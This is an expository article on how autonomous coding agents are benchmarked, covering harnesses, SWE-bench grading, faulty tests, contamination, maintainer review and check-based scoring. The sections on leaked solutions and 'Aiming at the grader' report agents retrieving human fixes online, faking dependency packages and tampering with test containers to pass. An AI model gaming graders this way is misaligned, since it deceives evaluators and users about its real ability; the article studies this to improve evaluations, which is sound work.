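# Evaluating autonomous coding agents: measuring success, rule adherence and output bloat together

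## What is measured when a coding agent is tested

An autonomous coding agent is a program that takes a written request, such as a bug report, and works on a codebase without further help until it finishes or reaches a limit. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and, increasingly, write whole programs. Researchers and vendors compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed grading method. The usual measure is the *resolve rate*, the share of attempted tasks for which the agent's code passes all the grading tests. The resolve rate doesn't measure whether the agent followed the project's rules, how much unnecessary material it left behind, how long it worked or what it cost, all of which matter to the people who maintain the code.

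### Model and harness

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes a coding agent as "a language model inside a harness". The language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file on its own. The *harness* is the software around it, which consists of the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, and the code that controls how much of the conversation to keep. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are commercial harnesses. mini-SWE-agent, which is popular with researchers, gives the model only a command line.

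Harnesses work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex CLI. The harness combines the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model answers with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model answers with a message and no tool call. That can take hundreds of tool calls, and if the prompt grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a condensed version and continues. The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and what it observed after each one.

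A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its harness together. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such scores mix the model's ability with the harness's design, and the harness can have a large effect. On one early set of bug-fixing tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% in one harness and 28.3% in another, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Recent models' pass rates seem to depend less on the harness. When Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, in work published in October 2026, no harness led consistently. The harness could still make a large difference to cost. With some models, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest, but with another it cost three to four times as much.

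### One test from start to finish

Most current tests follow the pattern of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Its tasks come from GitHub, where many programmers keep their code in *repositories* (a project's files and their change history). Each task pairs an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request that somebody has since resolved, with the repository as it stood just before the fix.

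One of these tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The *task text* is the issue as a user wrote it: the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code refers to a variable before giving it a value. The agent gets this text and the repository. Issues in SWE-bench average 195 words, and repositories average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

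The evaluator puts the repository into a *container*, an isolated environment with the right language version and libraries, so that every agent starts from the same state. Many evaluators also cut the container off from the internet so that agents can't look up the human fix. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched that fix from GitHub in 71% of trials, and the researchers discarded those runs.

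The agent works inside the container. It might search for `kernS`, read the function, reproduce the crash, edit a few lines and run the example again. One attempt at one task is a *trial*, and evaluators cap its length in steps, hours or both. Liu and Han grade trials that hit the cap like any others, and most of these trials fail. They exclude a trial from the count only when an infrastructure fault ended it.

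The agent hands in a *submission*, which here is a *patch*, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The human-written patches for the SWE-bench tasks change 32.8 lines in 1.7 files on average.

Then comes the grading. The evaluator applies the patch to a copy of the repository and runs *hidden tests*, small programs that the agent could not see while it worked. Some of them fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in. For the SymPy task, such a fail-to-pass test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` now returns `2*x/(x-1)`. Others, the pass-to-pass tests, succeed both before and after the human fix, and their purpose is to catch an agent that repairs one thing and breaks another. SWE-bench has a median of 51 of these per task. Writing $F_i$ and $P_i$ for the two sets of tests on task $i$, the result of the trial is

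$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test in } F_i \cup P_i \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the resolve rate over $N$ tasks is the average

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .$$

A patch that fails one of sixty tests scores zero, the same as a patch that does not apply. The agent's closing message does not affect the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say that the flight is booked, but the grader checks whether the reservation is in the database.

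Some benchmarks set tasks other than writing a patch. Terminal-Bench sets jobs at the command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source, and its tests inspect what the agent has left in the container. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts in each Terminal-Bench task: an instruction, a container, a test suite and a worked solution showing one valid approach. Harbor, a framework for running tests of this kind, needs only the first three, and its test script has to write a number to a file. That number can be a fraction, so all-or-nothing scoring is a convention rather than a technical requirement.

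### How tests became the standard

Researchers used to grade generated code mainly by its resemblance to a reference solution, for instance with BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation. But a task has many correct programs, most of which look nothing like the reference. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for running the code instead, as some work on translating between programming languages already did. They wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and found that the BLEU scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt each. HumanEval tested single functions. In October 2023, SWE-bench applied the same method to whole repositories, with 2,294 tasks selected from some 90,000 proposed code changes. Each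 selected change had to touch the project's tests and make at least one failing test pass, so that the tests could be used to grade solutions. The best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks selected after screening by 93 software developers. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of them.

Scores on that subset became standard in announcements of new models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In that post, OpenAI stopped reporting the score because of faulty tests and leaked solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Other researchers still use Verified, although the best models now solve nearly all of its tasks. Claude Opus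 5.5 resolved between 93% and 95% of 391 tasks in Liu and Han's three harnesses, a spread of about eight tasks. The resolve rate on this benchmark is therefore a poor way to detect differences that matter to users between agents of that class.

### Changing a repository and building from nothing

A patch fits into a structure that somebody else designed. The directories and the conventions about where things belong already exist, and thirty-odd new lines among 438,000 will not change the design much. An agent that builds a project from scratch makes all of those design decisions itself, and behavioural tests do not measure them.

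*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) takes this to its limit by giving agents a compiled program and its manual, but not the source code. The agents have to write a program that behaves the same, in any language and with any arrangement of files. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per task, feed inputs to the new program and compare its output with the original's. None of the nine models in the launch study of May 2026 fully resolved any of the 200 tasks, though GPT-5.5 solved one a week later, according to Snorkel AI, a data company that interviewed Yang.

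Among the 207 solutions that passed at least three quarters of their tests, the median project had 3 code files and 1,173 lines, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines for the human original. The agents tended to put everything in one or a few files at the top level. In the four models whose functions Yang and colleagues examined, the functions were far fewer than in the originals and somewhat longer. Some of the missing code is presumably missing functionality, since a solution could fail a quarter of its tests and still be included in the comparison. A single file may also be sensible for a small tool. Still, an agent can get most of the behaviour right with an architecture few maintainers would choose, and lose no points for it. These projects were also shorter than the human ones, which is a reason not to equate bloat with size.

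*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of work, with some of its 20 problems starting from a partial codebase and others from an empty one. Here too, the tests missed things such as the use of forbidden libraries, so the researchers added a code review to find them. For Codex with GPT-5, the test score fell from 79 on the partial codebases to 69 on the empty ones. For Codex with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 66 to 32. Both models are old now, but the drop suggests that a ranking on patches may not hold for new projects.

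### Five quantities and where to read them

A trial produces a submission, a trajectory and an elapsed time. A fuller evaluation derives five quantities from these.

| Quantity | What it is | Where the evaluator reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional success | Whether the software does what the task text asks, going by the hidden tests. | The submission |
| Intermediate checks | Whether particular steps or parts of the work came out right, whatever the final result. | Mostly the trajectory; the submission for finished parts |
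| Rule adherence | How far the submission and the work behind it obey stated rules other than the required behaviour. | The submission for rules about code, the trajectory for rules about conduct |
| Output bloat | Code, files or text in the submission that the task did not need. | The submission |
| Runtime and cost | How long the agent worked and what the use of the model cost. | The clock for time; the token counts logged with the trajectory for cost |

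Tokens are the word fragments in which vendors count and bill a model's input and output.

The case for the second row comes from *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026). Mullen and Gunderman, engineers at Google, object that when an end-to-end score drops a few points, the cause can't be identified from the score. So they also test single actions, such as whether an agent that has edited a build file runs the validator before it declares the job complete. Inspecting the finished file would not show whether the agent had done this.

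Some evaluators already collect several of these at once. In a sample task from Anthropic's guide, the agent must fix a login that accepts an empty password. The evaluation uses hidden tests, automatic code checkers and a second language model that grades code quality. It also checks for required tool calls and counts turns, tokens and seconds. Anthropic included all of these to show what is available, and says that most real evaluations need only tests and a quality grader. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, a public comparison by an independent testing firm, showed tokens, cost and working time per task, each separately from the score.

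### An invented example

In this made-up example, a small Python web application stores a shop's orders. It has a page for importing orders from CSV files (plain-text tables with commas between the values), so it already contains code to read them, called a CSV parser. An instruction file in the repository, `AGENTS.md`, forbids new third-party packages. The agent's task is to add a button that exports the order list as CSV. Three hidden tests check the exported file, and five check that the rest of the application still works.

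Agent A writes 38 lines in two existing files, using Python's built-in CSV module. Agent B makes the project require pandas, a large data-analysis library that the container happens to include. It also writes a second CSV parser to read its own export back in and leaves three scratch files in the main directory.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Task resolved | Yes | Yes |
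| Forbidden dependencies added | 0 | 1 |
| Scratch files left | 0 | 3 |
| Duplicate parsers | 0 | 1 |
| Working time | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |

Both agents get $r = 1$. If a hundred tasks went the same way, both would have a resolve rate of 100% and tie on a leaderboard.

Some of these differences are easier to find than others. A short script can catch the dependency, which is one line in a known file. The scratch files are visible in the directory, but an evaluator who collects the patch with an ordinary `git diff` will miss them because that command leaves out untracked files. To find the second parser, an evaluator has to compare the new code with the code already in the repository. Timing the run reveals the fifteen extra minutes, but only the trajectory can show whether agent B spent them debugging pandas or writing the parser. If agent B had deleted the parser and the scratch files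 just before finishing, the dependency would have been the only fault left in its submission, after the same twenty minutes of work.

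## What passing the tests shows about success

A task counts as resolved when the patch passes all of its fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Benchmark builders compile both lists by running the project's tests before and after applying the human fix, and they drop every test that fails after the fix. The human fix therefore passes by construction and an empty patch fails, but neither list depends on the task text. The programmers who wrote these tests wanted to check their own change, not to specify the task for others, so evidence is needed that the tests can serve as a specification.

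Four assumptions lie between "the tests pass" and "the agent can do such tasks":

- The tests check everything that the task text asks for.
- The tests accept every valid solution. (This matters because the resolve rate counts failures as well as passes.)
- The agent did not know the solution beforehand.
- The agent worked on the task and not on the grader.

A grader can go wrong in two directions. A *false positive* is a bad submission that it accepts, and a *false negative* is a good submission that it rejects. Let $C$ be the share of tasks on which an agent's patch really does what the task text asks, $\alpha$ the share of its bad patches that pass, and $\beta$ the share of its good patches that fail. The resolve rate is then

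$$R = (1-\beta)\,C + \alpha\,(1-C).$$

The two errors pull the score in opposite directions, so $R$ can look about right even when both are large.

### Bad patches that pass

One task in SWE-bench Verified asks for a change to Django, a Python web framework, so that it passes the password in an environment variable when it starts a database's command-line program. Environment variables must be strings, so the human fix first converts the password to a string. The hidden test uses only a password that is already a string, and 25 agent patches without the conversion passed it.

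In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps of this kind across the whole benchmark. They had GPT-5 write tests for code near the human fix that the existing tests never ran. It also wrote incorrect versions of the fix that still passed, and then tests to catch them. Of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The researchers read 100 of the patches that failed and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

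That figure depends on the new tests being fair, and at first some were not. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which a new test required something specific to the human fix. They corrected those tests before counting. Without those 53 tasks, the rejections fall to 1,683, or 15%. Cases like the Django one are also debatable, because the issue is a request for refactoring and, at least in the researchers' summary, does not mention passwords that are numbers.

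*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two lower counts of wrong patches: 7.8% of passing patches from three systems, and 12.75% of the patches from an early GPT-4 agent. The tests from *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen the benchmark, reject only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. But each method finds only the errors that its own tests trigger, so a low count is weak evidence that the remaining patches are right.

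Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also ran stronger tests on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent at the time scored 46%. The average score fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

### Good patches that fail

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, its evidence that the tests reject correct patches came from an audit of tasks that models often failed. It also audited SWE-bench Pro in July 2026.

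| | SWE-bench Verified (February 2026) | SWE-bench Pro (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Basis for selecting tasks to review | OpenAI's o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | An automatic filter flagged them |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | Five engineers per task; separately, AI agents supervised by a researcher |
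| Faulty tasks found | 59.4% of the 138, about 82 | 249 (engineers), 200 (agents) |
| Share of the whole benchmark | About 16%, as a minimum | 34.1% (engineers), 27.4% (agents) |

OpenAI found that 35.5% of the 138 Verified tasks had tests that require specific implementation details. One task from pylint, a Python code checker, involves adding type hints to diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a patch with the same logic under another name crashes before any test runs. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check behaviour that the task text doesn't request. For example, the human fix behind one SymPy task closed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the task text describes only one. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

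OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 16% is a minimum because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. It has since changed its verdict and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI reviewed the same flagged SWE-bench Pro tasks twice. In one review, agents built on Codex investigated each task several times inside its repository, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, engineers formed their own view from the task text, the tests and the human fix before they looked at the filter's analysis. OpenAI's published estimate, that about 30% of tasks are broken, lies between the two results. The reviewers found overly strict tests, task texts that were misleading or left out something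 the tests require, and tests that cover too little and so let bad patches through. The reviews disagreed most about tests that cover too little, which affected 4.1% of the benchmark in the agent review and 9.4% in the engineers' review.

Models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro by then, which is surprising if about 30% of its tasks are broken. Tests that cover too little explain part of this score, because they make a task easier. An agent may also guess an unstated requirement from the conventions of the surrounding code, or it may already know the human fix.

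In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues published a repaired version of the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), but this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because for 223 of the 480 they only changed grading files, such as scripts that ran all of a repository's tests when only a few were needed. The most common fault in the tasks themselves (141 cases) was that the tests enforced a requirement that the text never stated. In one task from the vuls project, two agents followed the instructions and reported a program as `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`.

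Repairs of this kind take a lot of work. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the benchmark. A revised instruction went in only if another engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, wrote a passing solution from the text alone. Of the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4%, and the lowest-scoring of the eleven systems, which uses Claude Haiku 5.5, resolves 87.2%. Flaws in the old version of the benchmark seem to have caused most of the strongest models' remaining failures on it.

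Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure both kinds of error on the unrepaired SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and asked a language model to judge the patches. Measured against those judgments, the tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. With $\alpha = 0.085$ and $\beta = 0.24$, an agent that correctly solves 80% of the tasks gets a resolve rate of 62.5%. Datacurve puts DeepSWE's error rates at 0.3% and 1.1%. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports 81% fewer grading errors for its new benchmark than for other leading ones. Both companies are judging their own product, and Datacurve's sample of 30 tasks is small.

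### Solutions known beforehand

*Contamination* means that a model was trained on a benchmark's tasks or solutions. The risk is high for SWE-bench because its tasks come from popular open-source projects, and AI companies train on the code of such projects. A remembered fix is still correct, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle users' bugs, which nobody has fixed yet.

To look for contamination in Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the human fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task text does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django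 had added this parameter around version 4.1. Contamination can therefore cancel out a false negative, because a model that has memorized the human fix can pass unfair tests.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much familiarity raises scores by disguising the repositories in Verified. They renamed files and functions, reordered and rewrote code without changing what it does, and reworded the issues. The scores of four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. Because the disguise might have made the code harder to work with, they also tried it on tasks newer than the models. Pass rates held there, although the agents took more steps, so the drop on the old tasks was probably due to lost familiarity.

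Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, removed the tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen. On tasks of medium difficulty, the resolve rates of the ten best submissions fell by more than 20% of their original value. The drop shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which Wu and colleagues attribute to newer models generalising better. The remaining tasks may also differ in difficulty from the ones removed, so memorisation could fail to explain some of the drop.

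Memorisation is still a problem in 2026. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents build whole projects from a specification, then checks how many of the overlapping 12-token sequences in their code also occur in the original. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each had between 24 and 30 tasks where more than half of the sequences did. Eight other models had no such task. Some vendors correct their scores for memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) mentions that Anthropic left tasks with signs of memorisation out of its headline scores when it released Opus 4.7.

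An agent with internet access can look up the fix instead of remembering it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and its own model, examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark from its rankings because of this kind of copying.

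An agent that copies a solution may still be able to solve the task without it. When Jain closed off access to solutions, the score of Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, far less than if it had failed every task on which it had copied. Dan and colleagues report a similar result for a frontier model that had copied the human fix on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the researchers blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them. In both cases, the agent seems to have been unable to solve roughly a quarter to a third of these tasks without copying.

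### Aiming at the grader

An agent can also pass by tampering with the test set-up. The original harness for SWE-bench Pro ran the hidden tests in the same container where the agent had worked. Dan and colleagues wrote a script that got a full score by changing only the container, without editing any source files. In milder cases, some real agents that had lost network access altered or faked packages that the project depends on, and these changes did not appear in the patch. The repaired benchmark applies each patch to a fresh copy of the container and runs the tests there, so changes outside the patch no longer count.

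*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes unearned passes from deliberate gaming. In one case, an agent asked to write tests fetched the project's own version of the test file and copied it, which is both. In another, an agent put its tests in the wrong file and still passed. That pass is also unearned, but the cause may be an unclear task or a grader that doesn't check for the right thing. Both cases count equally in the resolve rate, but they need different fixes, since better isolation of the container would not make an unclear task clearer.

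### What maintainers would accept

All of these checks use the task text as the standard. *Maintainers*, the programmers who decide which patches to *merge* into a project's code, may apply a different one. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches written by agents for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest, all projects in the benchmark. They reviewed the patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR deleted stray debugging files from the patches before the review.

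Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check its analysis's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. That assumption was wrong for one issue out of 27. This result and OpenAI's audit can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A weaker model fails mostly because its patch is bad. As models improve, those failures disappear and the ones caused by unfair tests remain.

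The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged in the past, and they accepted 68% of them. So maintainers are noisy graders too. METR treated 68% as the best result that anyone could get. If $p$ is the share of tasks on which a model's patch passes the tests and $m$ the share on which maintainers would merge it, the normalised gap is

$$p - \frac{m}{0.68}.$$

The normalised gap averaged 24.2 points over the five models, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with a raw gap, $p - m$, of 34.9 points. Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68% itself, which is based on only 47 patches and could easily be off by 13 points. By a rough calculation, that uncertainty puts the normalised gap somewhere between 18 and 30 points.

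Maintainers gave one main reason for rejecting each patch: it did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The reasons differed by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed but did not work. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. Better tests could catch patches that pass but do not work, but they would not help much with the quality complaints, which concern things that behavioural tests do not measure.

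METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write code that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after review, and METR thinks better prompts could remove many of the quality complaints. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on every contribution, and may have recognised some of the human patches. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. All the patches came from one benchmark and one harness, and no model was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown. METR found signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but calls this weak evidence. The difference is not statistically significant if one counts only models that were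 the best of their time.

An earlier pilot, from August 2025, gave a starker result. In METR's *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. But only four of those 15 had passed the tests. Even if each of the four had a 50% chance of being accepted, reviewers would reject all four one time in sixteen.

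The pilot was also more demanding. Its tasks were much larger (human solutions averaged over 500 lines, against about 17 in the later study), and METR counted missing tests and documentation as faults. None of the four passing patches had adequate tests, three had poor documentation, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch fit to merge. The original programmers took 1.3 hours per task, so even these patches might have saved a maintainer some time.

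### Whether the ranking survives

Defenders of test-based scores can grant most of this and reply that no other signal is as cheap or as repeatable. Anyone can rerun the tests on a new model at once. METR had to recruit and pay four maintainers for verdicts on 296 patches, and those maintainers turned down about a third of the human ones. METR itself says that benchmarks still carry signal and that people may use them to compare models. For a comparison, the level of the scores matters less than their order. If agents A and B have the same error rates, the formula for $R$ gives

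$$R_A - R_B = (1-\alpha-\beta)(C_A - C_B).$$

Faulty tests then shrink the difference between two agents but leave the better one ahead. With Datacurve's error rates, a true difference of 20 points shows up as 13.5.

Error rates vary between agents, enough that Yu and colleagues' stronger tests changed the leaderboard. The rank correlation between the old and new leaderboards was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. All 30 agents changed places. The leader dropped to fifth, but the top five had started within 2.4 points of each other, so small changes were enough to reorder them. A ranking by tests seems good enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to order agents with similar scores.

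Leaked solutions especially distort rankings, because some models exploit them much more than others. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain compared Cursor's model Composer 2.5 with Claude Opus 4.6. Composer was 2.8 points ahead when agents could look up fixes and 4.5 points behind when they could not.

Even with good tests and a closed network, it is hard to rank agents that solve nearly every task. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are two tasks apart out of 642, well within the margin of error. Dan and colleagues therefore also report results on a Hard split of 51 tasks, which changes the order lower in the ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set, 94.9% to 93.2%, but loses on the Hard split, 58.8% to 88.2%.

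## Partial progress and intermediate checks

The resolve rate is all-or-nothing, so it doesn't show partial progress or how the agent worked. Evaluators recover some of that information with *intermediate checks*, a term that covers three different measurements.

Suppose an agent is asked to add a CSV export button to a shop's web application. An evaluator can grade the finished product by level, from whether the application starts, to whether the page with the button loads, to whether the exported file is correct. The evaluator can also divide the work into *milestones*, such as a working export function that no button calls yet, and record how far the agent got. A third option is to search the trajectory, for instance to see whether the agent opened an exported file before declaring the job done.

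Passing a basic check, such as running without errors, is weak evidence that a program works. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, had coding agents write evaluation software. Such software can run without errors and still return the same score no matter what the evaluated agent did. They therefore count a program as a success only if it runs and gives meaningful results the first time. By that standard, their system succeeded 65% of the time, but only 30% once they removed its specialised instructions, templates and documentation.

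Milestones are harder to measure because hidden tests normally run only at the end. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked around this by replaying trajectories. Three language models marked the point where an agent first had a complete solution it could have submitted. The researchers then reran the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh container and ran the official tests. Across ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 31.9% of the first solutions were right, compared with 57.3% of the final ones. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 49.2% and 78.7%. So a large part of these agents' success came from revising a complete but wrong solution.

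### From single checks to whole tasks

The *check pass rate* is the share of individual checks that pass. *Strict success* counts a task only if every required check passes. If a task has $n$ checks and an agent passes each one with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of strict success is

$$S = p^n .$$

If a task has 20 independent checks and an agent passes each one 95% of the time, it passes all of them on about 36% of tasks ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). To succeed on 90% of tasks, it would need to pass each check about 99.5% of the time.

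Real failures are not independent. Let $k$ be the average number of failed checks on the tasks that have at least one failure. An average task has $n(1-p)$ failed checks, so

$$S = 1 - \frac{n(1-p)}{k} .$$

In the example, tasks fail one check on average. If every task fails exactly one, then $k = 1$ and strict success is zero. If 5% of the tasks fail all 20 checks and the rest fail none, then $k = 20$ and strict success is 95%. The check pass rate is 95% in both cases. Independent failures fall between these cases, with $k \approx 1.6$.

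Failures cluster because several checks often depend on the same code. For example, a program that doesn't start fails all of them. Failures also cluster on harder tasks. Strict success is therefore higher than $p^n$, although it can still be far below the check pass rate.

### GameASG-Bench

*GAMEASG-BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports both numbers for nine combinations of model and harness. In each of its 47 tasks, the agent writes a complete browser game in one HTML file. The tasks cover 12 genres, and 15 of the games are in 3D. The task documents also require four testing functions, which reset the game, load a prepared situation, perform a player's action and report the game's state. The agent can read this specification but not the checks.

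The 336 source checks mostly look for text patterns in the code, and a pattern can match inside a comment. The 885 behaviour checks run the game in a browser. Of these, 102 are prerequisites (the game launches and the test functions exist), 534 test core mechanics and 249 test extras. Strict success requires passing all the source, prerequisite and core checks, about 21 per game.

| Model | Strict success | Source checks | Prerequisites | Core | Extras | All behaviour checks |
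|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 26 of 47 (55.3%) | 98.0% | 99.0% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 (51.1%) | 99.6% | 91.2% | 89.9% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 21 (44.7%) | 98.9% | 100.0% | 89.7% | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 (38.3%) | 99.4% | 98.0% | 86.7% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 (31.9%) | 99.6% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 (31.9%) | 97.7% | 98.0% | 86.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
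| GLM-5.2 | 11 (23.4%) | 98.8% | 91.2% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| Hunyuan-3 | 10 (21.3%) | 98.3% | 96.1% | 78.2% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 7 (14.9%) | 98.3% | 91.2% | 64.5% | 75.4% | 70.6% |

The source checks barely separate the agents. GPT-6-Astra's results are close to the 20-check example. Going by the published rates, it failed about 47 of the 972 required checks, which is one per game and a pass rate of 95%. If the failures were independent, the strict success rate would be about 36%. The actual rate was 55% because the failures fell on only 21 games, about 2.2 on each. For MiniMax-M3, the same calculation gives less than 1%, but the actual rate was 15%.

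Clustering of failures can also reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 5 failed slightly more of the required checks than GPT-5.6-Sol (roughly 64 versus 59), but its failures fell in 23 games rather than 26, so it ranked higher on strict success. Each agent made only one attempt per game, so a three-game lead could easily be due to chance.

Some failures show why a high check pass rate is not enough. GPT-6-Astra's version of *Diner Dasher* passed every source, prerequisite and extra check, but dragging an item to a customer with mouse or touch did nothing. In other cases, strict success may be too harsh. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash's *Turbo Smash Beast*, loading a prepared situation through the test functions stopped the game's clock, and the checks for acceleration and coasting failed. The agent had driven the car successfully from a freshly loaded page, so an ordinary player might never encounter this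 fault. The task did require working test functions, but one defect in them caused several driving checks to fail.

Strict success also compounds the errors of individual checks. If each of 20 checks wrongly rejects a good submission 0.5% of the time, independently, then about 10% of good submissions fail. To guard against bad checks, Zhang and colleagues verified a working version of each game by hand and confirmed that it passed every required check. This shows that every task is solvable, but the checks could still reject a valid game with a different design.

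The agents' use of resources had little to do with their success. The figures below are averages per game.

| Model | Size of the game (KB) | Input tokens (thousands) | Output tokens (thousands) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 78.8 | 896 | 55.5 | $4.44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.5 | 12,633 | 142.4 | $11.85 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.7 | 1,383 | 45.7 | $1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.2 | 13,038 | 203.6 | $0.25 |
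| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.3 | 12,944 | 202.9 | $0.74 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.5 | 1,264 | 72.3 | $2.55 |
| GLM-5.2 | 60.3 | 1,067 | 47.0 | $0.62 |
| Hunyuan-3 | 52.9 | 2,475 | 88.9 | $0.18 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 81.8 | 4,919 | 71.1 | $0.41 |

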